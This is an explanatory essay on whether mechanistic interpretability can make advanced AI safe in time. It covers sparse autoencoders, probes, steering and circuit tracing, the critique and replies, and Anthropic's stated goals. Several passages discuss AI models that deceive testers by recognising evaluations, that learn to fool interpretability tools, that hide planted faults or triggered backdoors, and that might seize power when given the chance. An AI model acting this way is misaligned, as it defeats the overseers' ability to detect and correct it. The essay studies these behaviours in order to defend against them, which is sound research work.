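# Interpretability as the main route to AI safety: what the strategy assumes and whether it can work in time

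## What does it mean to understand an AI model from the inside?

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs, by examining what happens inside it. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the parts and steps of a model's computation. Some researchers and company leaders hope to make advanced AI safe mainly through interpretability. They would find the concepts and computations inside a model and check them for deception or other faults before anyone relies on it. This can work only if people can understand the insides of the largest models, and if good enough tools exist before dangerous systems do.

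"Understanding" an AI model can mean many things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. This standard is demanding, because a plausible explanation of a network doesn't meet it if the explanation predicts nothing.

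### Weights and activations

People write the instructions that determine what an ordinary program does, but nobody writes such instructions for a language model. Developers choose an architecture (today usually a transformer), a very large body of text and a training procedure. The procedure gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the prediction would have been a little better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". The weights hold everything the model has learned, but nobody chose them individually and they have no labels.

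Training can produce strange methods. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they change with every prompt. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, often thousands, and every layer reads that list and adds something to it. The attention part of a layer carries information from one token's list to another's. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

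Anyone who has the weights can see all of this. A researcher can record every activation, and can also overwrite any of them partway through the computation to see the effect. No one can do this in a living brain with similar precision. But the numbers have no obvious meaning.

### Features and circuits

The obvious place to look for meaning is a single neuron, one entry in the list of numbers inside an MLP. This sometimes worked in early vision models but mostly failed in language models. Amodei recalls vision neurons that detected cars by drawing on other neurons that detected wheels lower in the image. In language models, a few neurons had a clear meaning, but the great majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

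Attention therefore moved from the neuron to the feature: a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, usually modelled as a direction in a high-dimensional space. A list of 4,000 activations is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a feature is an arrow in that space, which may draw on hundreds of neurons at once. To measure how strongly the feature is present, multiply the entries of the arrow by the matching entries of the activations and add up the results (the dot product). On this picture the activations h for a given input are roughly a weighted sum of arrows:

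h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the fixed direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature on this input. An early sign that networks work somewhat like this came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. If you subtract the list for "man" from the list for "king" and add the list for "woman", the result is close to the list for "queen".

A lot of evidence supports the idea that some concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, but how far this linear picture extends is an open question. Known counterexamples include concepts that lie along curved surfaces in the space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods up to mid-2026, treats the linear picture as a useful approximation rather than a universal law.

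Researchers also haven't settled what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential paper from Anthropic and Harvard, Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered several definitions. If any function of the input qualifies, then "cat plus car" is a feature, which seems wrong. If only concepts that people understand qualify, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model has discovered that chemists have not. They leaned towards defining features as properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, but acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

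A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation. Amodei gives the standard example, in which a user asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together then trigger "Austin". The answer alone could not reveal these steps, because a model that had simply memorised an association between Dallas and Austin would give the same answer.

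### Superposition

The leading explanation for why a network mixes its concepts together is superposition, which means the network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. A small example shows why this can help despite the interference.

A network with room for only two numbers, which stores each input as a point on a plane, can represent three features as arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart. It stores an input by adding up the arrows of the active features. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. Real networks usually follow such a step with a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

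| Active features | Raw readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readouts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is all negative, so ReLU removes it and the network recovers the input perfectly. When two are active, each partly cancels the other, and the network recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows sum to zero and the information is lost.

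Whether the triangle reduces error depends on how often features are on together. Suppose each feature is either fully on or off, and is on for one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Two or more are then on together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. The alternative is to give two features their own axes and discard the third. The average squared error, summed over the three features, is 0.01 if one is discarded and about 0.00015 with the triangle. If each feature is instead on half the time, features often coincide, and the triangle becomes the worse choice, with an error of 0.56 against 0.50 for discarding one. Superposition therefore works when features are rare, as most concepts are. Few sentences mention Dallas, for example, and fewer mention both Dallas and photosynthesis.

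Elhage and colleagues showed that networks find such arrangements by themselves in training. They generated artificial inputs x in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A tiny network had to squeeze x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the arrows, Wᵀ (the same matrix turned on its side) takes the dot products, and b is a learned offset that can cancel small amounts of interference. The network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the data had no zeros, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more features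 than it has dimensions, because nothing removes the interference.

A space of n dimensions can hold only n arrows at exact right angles to one another, but the number it can hold at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore, in principle, hold a vast number of features, each interfering only slightly with the others.

Superposition has been demonstrated only in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but later experiments also produced them in networks with no shortage of neurons.

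### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few arrows from a large hidden collection, then a method that recovers the collection would undo the jumble. The standard method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the model. The encoder, made of the matrix E and the offset b, turns h into z, a much longer list with one entry for each feature in the dictionary, giving the strength of that feature. The decoder D is the dictionary itself: each of its columns is one feature's arrow. Multiplying D by z adds up the arrows in the stated strengths and yields ĥ, the attempted copy of h. Training adjusts E, b and D to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over activations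 from a large body of text:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the activations h and their copy ĥ. The sparsity penalty, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, which is small when few features are active. The researcher picks λ, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error.

In the triangle example, the penalty favors the true combination of features over another that fits equally well. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the stored point equals the first arrow plus the second. It also equals twice the first plus twice the second plus the third, because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel out. Both combinations reproduce the point exactly, but the true one has a penalty of 2 and the other has a penalty of 5.

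Counting the active features would be a more natural penalty than adding up their strengths, but a count does not change when a strength changes slightly, so it cannot guide the small adjustments made in training. With the sum, training could lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening every arrow to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the arrows at length 1. Even then, the penalty pushes strengths below their true values, and several newer designs drop it and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

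The method produces a dictionary of unlabelled features. To label a feature, people, or increasingly another AI model, read the passages on which it is most active and guess what concept they share. Barez and colleagues list the checks this guess should pass: removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's behaviour, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither should disturb much else. A low loss doesn't show that a label passes these checks. It shows only that the dictionary describes the activations compactly, which different dictionaries can do about equally well. Sharkey and colleagues raise a deeper limitation, which is that the method breaks down a network's activations but doesn't describe the weights that produce them. It is harder still to establish whether the dictionaries stay faithful in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

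### Probes, steering and circuit tracing

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts to start from. Researchers collect inputs with and without the property, record the activations on each, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b separates the two groups. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well there, the original accuracy reflects the probe's flexibility more than anything about the model. To test whether the model uses the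 property, researchers can delete the direction w from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. If it does, that is evidence that the model relied on the direction. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Whether the model uses the property may matter little when the probe serves only as an alarm, since a correlation is good enough as long as it persists on the inputs where the alarm has to work.

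Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations, replacing h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Researchers often compute v by averaging the activations on examples of one behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtracting the average on examples of the opposite behaviour. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude", as Amodei recounts, brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Because steering is an intervention, it can show that pushing along a direction changes a behaviour, which is causal evidence that a probe alone cannot provide. It still does not explain the behaviour, because a strong push can change several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through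 a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. A direction that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

Circuit tracing tries to map the whole path from prompt to answer. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers first build a stand-in for the model in which sparse features replace the MLPs. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict what the MLPs add to the running list of activations. For one chosen prompt, researchers fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add correction terms so that the stand-in's activations match the original's exactly. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one, and prune the resulting graph until a person can read it. The graph might show a chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". It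 is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers can test by suppressing "Texas" in that model, after which "Austin" should become less likely. Even a graph that passes this test covers only one prompt and doesn't explain the attention patterns or whatever is in the correction terms. The part left to the correction terms can be large. When the transcoder's output fully replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts.

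### White-box and black-box methods

All of these are white-box methods, which inspect a model's internals. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs, outputs and chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Examples include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Reading the chain of thought is also black-box because the model produces that text, which need not match the underlying computation.

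Black-box testing is quick, takes few resources, and measures what the model does, which is what people ultimately care about. But any test set is finite, and two models can give identical answers on every test while computing them differently, one by a method that generalises and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. White-box methods can in principle tell the two apart. They take more researcher time and computing power, and they require access to the weights or activations, which outside testers of commercial models often lack.

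Whether a method is white-box or black-box does not determine whether it gives causal evidence. A probe is a white-box tool, but on its own it finds only correlations. Changing one word of a prompt and comparing the answers is a black-box experiment, and it gives good causal evidence about the effect of that word, though it doesn't show how the model got from the word to the answer.

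## Why would interpretability be the main route to safety, and what must be true for that?

The case for relying on interpretability begins with the fact that a deceptive model can pass black-box tests. Such a model behaves well in tests while pursuing aims its developers would reject. If it is capable enough, it can recognise a test, work out what the testers hope to see, and do that. Its answers then match those of a safe model, so testers can find a difference only by examining its internals. Amodei compares behavioural testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, where you may learn something from how they answer but wouldn't rely on it.

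Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Let p be the chance, before any testing, that a model is deceptive. Let a be the chance that a deceptive model passes the tests, and b the chance that a safe one does. Once the model has passed:

P(deceptive | passed) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a equals b, the right-hand side equals p, so a developer who put the chance of deception at 10% should still put it at 10% after a thousand perfect scores. Now suppose, with invented figures, that a tool that reads the model's internals flags 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A clean scan would lower the developer's estimate from 10% to about 1.2%. If the tool flagged only half of deceptive models, the estimate would fall to about 5.5%.

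The argument needs a to be very close to b, and testers can try to widen the gap. They can ask many copies of a model the same question, with no way for the copies to coordinate, and look for inconsistencies in the answers. They can edit the chain of thought so that the model seems to have already concluded that nobody is testing it. A large enough set of tests will catch a model that slips up once in a thousand times. Even where behavioural tests can't settle the matter, examining the model's internals may not settle it either.

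### How the argument developed

The early case for interpretability rested on catching ordinary faults in models rather than deception. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) sets out Evan Hubinger's understanding of how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought artificial general intelligence could be made safe. Olah called it a pretty accurate description in a comment under the post. The first item is an audit before release, which would give developers a "mulligan", or second chance. If the tools showed that a model had learned the wrong thing, such as a rough proxy for its goal, developers could throw it out and try again. Hubinger added the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

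By March 2023 the deceptive model had become the central case. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides possible futures into three groups. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large research effort can avert it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic expected that, if its other research went well, its models would pass even very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. Such results would fit both a very optimistic scenario and one of the most pessimistic. Anthropic wrote that telling the two apart "seems nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability", and called the project "a big, risky bet".

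Between 2019 and 2023, the audit came to cover the case that Hubinger had set aside. An audit would be most valuable in that case, but it is also most likely to fail there.

Two months after Anthropic's statement, Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described what complete success might look like. People want to be able to say that a model will never lie to them or manipulate them. That claim covers every possible input, including ones unlike anything in the tests, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance over a set of inputs. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 on inputs from the same source. Olah hoped that researchers could go through a complete set of the model's features one by one, and so draw conclusions about all of its behaviour. He called the idea vague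 and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

### From understanding to safety

Knowing how a model works does not by itself make it safe. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, listed 20 ways interpretability might help with safety. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) disputes almost all of them. Most of the proposals follow one of five routes.

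The argument from deception implies a need for the audit before release in particular. Olah's team at OpenAI practised this audit as a game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The team wanted a method that would catch problems reliably.

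Monitoring happens after release. A probe uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds little computation and a company can run it on every request. When the probe fires, it can trigger a check that takes more computation, such as a second model that reads the chain of thought.

Diagnosis and repair come after someone has noticed a problem. Amodei compares this to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post that interpretability could show whether a model involved in an alarming incident was deceptive, was exploiting a badly specified goal, or didn't know some relevant fact. Each would need a different remedy.

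Without a remedy, a second chance may be worth little. The tool from the earlier example flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of safe ones. If training produces a deceptive model 99% of the time, a developer who keeps retraining until a scan comes back clean will end up with a deceptive model in about 91% of cases. Charbel-Raphaël quotes Charlie Steiner making the same point, that training again is not like flipping a coin again because the next attempt will probably fail too unless the developers understand what went wrong.

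Interpretability could also improve training. Hubinger reports Olah's idea of rewarding a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Engineers who understood why one model worked could also design the next with less trial and error. Olah compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has only seen bridges built that way might not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but after seeing one proper structural analysis, they would notice if a later bridge lacked one.

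Finally, interpretability could contribute to safety by producing evidence that persuades other people. Anthropic saw its role in a pessimistic scenario as showing that safety techniques don't work and warning others. Amodei thinks that interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that autonomous AI is dangerous. He doubts that even companies within democratic countries would slow down without such evidence, and thinks a slowdown would be "just barely possible" with it.

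Olah also made a more radical proposal, to avoid building AI that acts in the world. People would train a model on data, read out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. He called this "microscope AI" and thought it unlikely to compete with systems that act. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year later, pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing new from looking inside them. Work from 2023 that Charbel-Raphaël discusses is a partial exception. Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players.

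### Six premises

For interpretability to carry most of the weight, six things have to be true.

1. The internals have a structure that people or their tools can grasp. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, gives its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Olah believed in 2019 that this was possible, though the resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Hubinger counted this belief among the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety. In his review, Filan answered that simple concepts may still be hard to recover. People grasp everyday concepts easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to find them in the brain's wiring and chemistry. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that the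 field's impact on safety increasingly seemed to depend on whether it could deal with superposition.

2. The structure stays within reach in frontier models. Olah's guess in 2019 was that clarity would fall, rise and fall again as models improved. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and make do with muddled ones. Stronger models should then become clearer until about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people. If he was right, the method would weaken at about the point where the danger grows. Hubinger thought that overseers with AI assistance might keep going where unaided people could not. Olah later accepted that interpretability might have to rely on such automation, but he worried about trusting one AI to audit another.

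3. The tools find problems that nobody specified in advance. A probe detects a property that someone thought to look for, whereas an audit for deception has to find whatever is there. The deception may not even be there at the time of the scan. Hubinger has argued, in a passage that Charbel-Raphaël quotes, that a model which has never had a chance to seize power need not be planning to seize it, just as a robot that cleans a factory needs no plan for finding itself in a jungle. It might still take the chance when one came. Features are also ambiguous, as Charbel-Raphaël points out. One that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun.

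4. The tools stay reliable when training pushes against them. If developers reward a model for looking honest to a tool, training may make it honest or may teach it to fool the tool, and the reward is the same in both cases. Olah and his co-authors were already warning of this before 2019. Amodei would therefore treat interpretability like a hidden exam, with results that training never sees directly. He adds that even looking at the results and then adjusting the training leaks a little information each time, so developers should not do it often within one training run. This restricts two of the proposed uses. Rewarding a model for its reasoning spends the tool's independence quickly, and repeated rounds of scanning and treatment spend it slowly.

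5. The tools mature before anyone needs them. Amodei calls this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and in April 2025 he was not sure that interpretability would win.

6. Developers act on what the tools show. Shah once put the difficulty as a dilemma, which Charbel-Raphaël also quotes. If the audit finds nothing wrong with a safe model, the model would have been safe without it. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, its developer holds it back and a less careful one releases something similar. The audit makes a difference only if the finding changes what other developers do, or if the first developer can fix the fault quickly enough.

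All six premises must be true for the strategy to work. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about a quarter. They aren't independent, since clear structure at small scale makes clear structure at large scale more likely, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly confidence falls as the number of required premises grows.

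The audit for deception needs nearly everything on the list, but some of the other routes need much less. A monitor for one known danger can work without a full account of the model and doesn't have to discover anything unforeseen. Diagnosis starts from a problem someone has already seen. A single well-documented case might be enough to persuade outsiders.

### The only route, the main route or one layer

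People who favour interpretability have disagreed about how much AI safety should depend on it. The strongest view, which Nanda says he used to hold, is that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In 2025, after reading Amodei's essay, Nanda wrote a rebuttal of the claim that nothing else could reliably detect deception in advanced AI. He then corrected the post, because Amodei does not explicitly make that claim, and a footnote in the essay says that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk. Anthropic's phrase "nearly impossible with other approaches" is closer to the claim, but it refers only to the question of whether a model that passes every test is really safe.

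A more moderate view makes interpretability the main route in at least some scenarios. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that in "medium-hard scenarios", success at mechanistic interpretability "seems like our best bet". In easier scenarios, it expected to get a long way by refining existing training methods. In the hardest, it expected that understanding a model would mostly help to prove that nobody should build it. Interpretability would therefore help most where the problem is too hard for training and testing alone, but still easy enough that people can fix the problems they find.

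The third view treats interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and much of the same Anthropic document supports it. The company described six research directions. It thought the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities might be to scale up supervision by having AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Nanda now holds this view too, having concluded that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are likely to be highly reliable against superintelligence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier talk about sparse autoencoders, he called the field one path with potential and said he was not claiming it was the only one. Anthropic's interpretability team now describes its goal with similar caution, as finding problems that are "hard to see from the outside".

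A single layer has to meet a lower standard. It can miss a lot and still be worth having if it catches some of what the other layers miss.

### The 2023 critique and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, doubted that interpretability met even this standard. He argued that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Nanda's list included predicting what future models will do, with a sudden jump in language models' ability to copy patterns as an example. Charbel-Raphaël replied that researchers had found the jump by measuring performance during training, and that interpretability only showed afterwards which parts of the network were responsible. People had found ways around a chatbot's safeguards by talking to it. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he expected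 that it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

He wanted researchers to put more effort into prevention. He thought the first AI systems able to carry out a dangerous plan would probably have to reason in writing, so developers should keep that writing in plain English and monitor it. He also thought interpretability research could do harm by giving a false sense of control, helping companies build more capable models and drawing in too many newcomers. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. He put coordination between developers and governments first because, he argued, people would still be in danger even if they fully understood AI, as they are with atomic bombs.

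His examples are good evidence about the models of 2023, which did little to hide their faults. Black-box methods have the advantage with such models. The argument from deception is about models that would hide their faults well enough to remove that advantage, and neither side had one to study.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole way of reasoning in a reply to Charbel-Raphaël. He wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that interpretability is the best available way to learn how deep learning works. He thought this understanding was also how people would come to build AI that is safe by design. Charbel-Raphaël answered that the same argument would justify almost any basic research. Ngo did agree that too many junior researchers had probably gone into interpretability.

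Shah defended the work because it might produce new abilities that other safety methods could use. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each might criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. He also thought two of the objections were too broad, since any method of building aligned models might help capabilities research, and a model might learn to fool any such method. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought much of the critique was that existing work was unimpressive, and he replied that people could do better work.

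Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took a position between the two sides. He thought that simpler, top-down ways of studying a model had a clear use, but that mechanistic interpretability would probably be useful only if it succeeded very ambitiously, meaning that researchers could pick almost any part of a model at random and explain most of what training had put there. He estimated that fully explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing explanations were nowhere near this and mostly covered the easiest parts. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, raised the possibility of subsidising the field like an infant industry, before it can compete, because it seems promising.

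Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed each claim in his post and withdrew the warning that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. Sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected, and simple probes were surprisingly good at catching models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. He now thought it slightly too strong to say that auditing for deception was out of reach, and claimed only that it was much simpler without interpretability. He rated his central claim as uncertain but still thought it basically right, because he could not name one mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

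## What have Anthropic's leaders said interpretability will do, and by when?

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that a much better tool, an "MRI for AI", would exist within 5 to 10 years. Only the first date is near, and it applies to the less capable tool.

### What the "MRI" would do

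Amodei wanted the equivalent of an MRI scanner for AI models, and described it in a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. The weaker form would be a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The checkup is a much less demanding goal because it could find problems without explaining the whole model.

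Amodei expected benefits beyond catching deception. Developers discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but if they could see well enough inside a model, they might block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Companies could use models in finance and safety-critical work, where they hold back because nobody can put firm limits on the models' mistakes. Mortgage lenders, who by law must be able to explain their decisions, could use them too. Biologists could learn from the patterns models have found in DNA and proteins. If people ever decided that AI models might deserve moral consideration, Amodei thought interpretability would also be crucial for judging their wellbeing, because developers might accidentally train a model to pretend to be okay.

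He acknowledged that much was still missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the company had found about 3% at most. Researchers had also traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions. Even with a complete list, they would still have to work out how to use it to make models safer. On that question, he cited an exercise in which a "red team" planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This suggests the tools can help in an investigation, but it doesn't show how the teams would have done with interpretability alone.

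### A goal for 2027 and a bet for the 2030s

The bet was that interpretability would become "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years of April 2025, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal covers only detection, so developers would know that something is wrong but not what is wrong or where it comes from. The goal also covers only "most" problems and doesn't mention very advanced AI, so a tool that worked on the models of 2027 would meet it even if it failed on later ones.

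Amodei said he would bet strongly on the MRI if progress continued on its current path. He gave no odds for the 2027 goal, and a company can sensibly set a goal it may well miss. Missing the goal would not rule out an MRI later, and Anthropic could meet the goal with something that never develops into one, such as a large set of probes for known faults.

He considered interpretability urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. If they come that early, the MRI will probably arrive years too late by his own estimates, and people will have to rely on whatever work toward the 2027 goal has produced.

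### What would count as meeting the goal

Judging whether the goal has been met requires deciding which "problems" count. They could be faults that researchers plant, faults discovered after release, or every fault a model has, including those nobody ever finds. People care most about the full set, which nobody can count. "Most" is also ambiguous. If it means more than half by number, a tool that caught nine harmless quirks and missed one tendency to deceive would score 90%.

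"Reliably" could describe two very different tools. Suppose a narrow tool always detects 60% of the kinds of fault and never detects the rest, while a patchy tool has a 60% chance of detecting any given fault. Both catch 60% on average, but only the narrow tool reliably detects most problems in the ordinary sense. The patchy tool might still be more useful. If its misses were independent, scanning a model three times would raise its detection rate to about 94%, whereas repeated scans with the narrow tool would find nothing new.

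The most practical test uses planted faults. A red team could prepare 20 models with one hidden fault each and mix them with 20 clean ones, and auditors would search all 40 using only interpretability tools. A tool that catches half of all faults on average would find 14 or more of the 20 by luck about 6% of the time, and 15 or more about 2% of the time, so 15 would be a reasonable pass mark for "most". The test would also need a limit on false alarms, because a tool that flagged every model would catch all 20 faults. This reading fits the essay best, because the blue-team exercise was a small version of the test. The test's weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

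A harder test would use faults that nobody planted. The company would publish its interpretability audit's findings at release, and a year later an outside group would compare them with every serious fault found by then, by any method. The comparison would leave out faults that everyone had missed, but a method ecologists use to count animals can estimate their number. Suppose an interpretability team finds 12 faults in a model, a separate team using behavioural tests finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The interpretability team has then found 6 of the other team's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the faults, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. The estimate assumes that faults one team misses are no harder than average for the other to find. Both teams could miss well-hidden deception, in which case the true total is above 20 and the interpretability team found less than 60% of the faults.

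The goal could also mean that interpretability finds problems other methods miss. To test this, a developer could give one group of auditors every available tool, give another group everything except interpretability, and count the problems only the first group finds. This count could differ a lot from the detection rate, because a tool that detects 10% of problems, all missed by ordinary testing, adds more than one that detects 90% when ordinary testing already finds the same ones. The added value is the most important measure for a strategy motivated by the fear of dangerous models that pass every behavioural test.

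Even if a tool passed a test on planted faults, a lot of doubt about deception would remain. If it caught 60% of deceptive models, with the same 5% false alarm rate as in the earlier example, a clean scan would lower the estimated chance that a model is deceptive only from 10% to about 4.5%.

### Proposals for winning time

Amodei wanted more people to work on interpretability. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He said Anthropic would try to turn its own work into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations, and that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest too. He also appealed to academics, who can do much of the work without huge computing resources, and especially to neuroscientists, who could collect data from artificial networks much more easily than from brains.

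He did not want governments to require the scans at that stage, because it wasn't clear what such a law should make companies do. He wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were more responsible. By January 2026, California had passed SB 53 and New York had passed the RAISE Act, both with Anthropic's support. Both laws require companies to disclose their safety practices but exempt those with annual revenue under $500 million.

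His most ambitious proposal was to limit exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies had a clear lead as they approached the most powerful AI, they could use part of it to get interpretability right and still finish ahead. He thought a lead of one or two years could decide whether the MRI was ready in time. If the United States and China reached the most powerful AI at the same time, he thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible. The proposal works only if the lead exists and companies use it to be cautious, and he doubted that companies would.

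In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's proposals for chip controls and AI regulation. He also wrote that chip controls could gain a few years at most, because autocracies would eventually make their own chips. Anthropic (2026) has since set itself a deadline in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. By January 15, 2027, it will publish policy options for dealing with the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

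### What Amodei and his colleagues have said since

In the January 2026 essay, interpretability is one of four defences against AI systems that act dangerously on their own. The others are better training, monitoring models in use and publishing the problems found, and coordination through industry and law. Amodei thought Anthropic could feasibly train its model Claude in 2026 so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document that describes the values and character the company wants it to have. The essay gives no date for interpretability as a defence and does not mention the 2027 goal.

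He argued that good training would not be enough by itself, because a more capable model will meet situations that nobody has tested. He said people could "in principle" look inside a model to work out what it would do in a situation they can't create, and to tell whether it was saying something it believed to be false or hiding what it could do. Anthropic had begun to use interpretability in audits before release, to look for signs of deception, power-seeking or different behaviour under evaluation.

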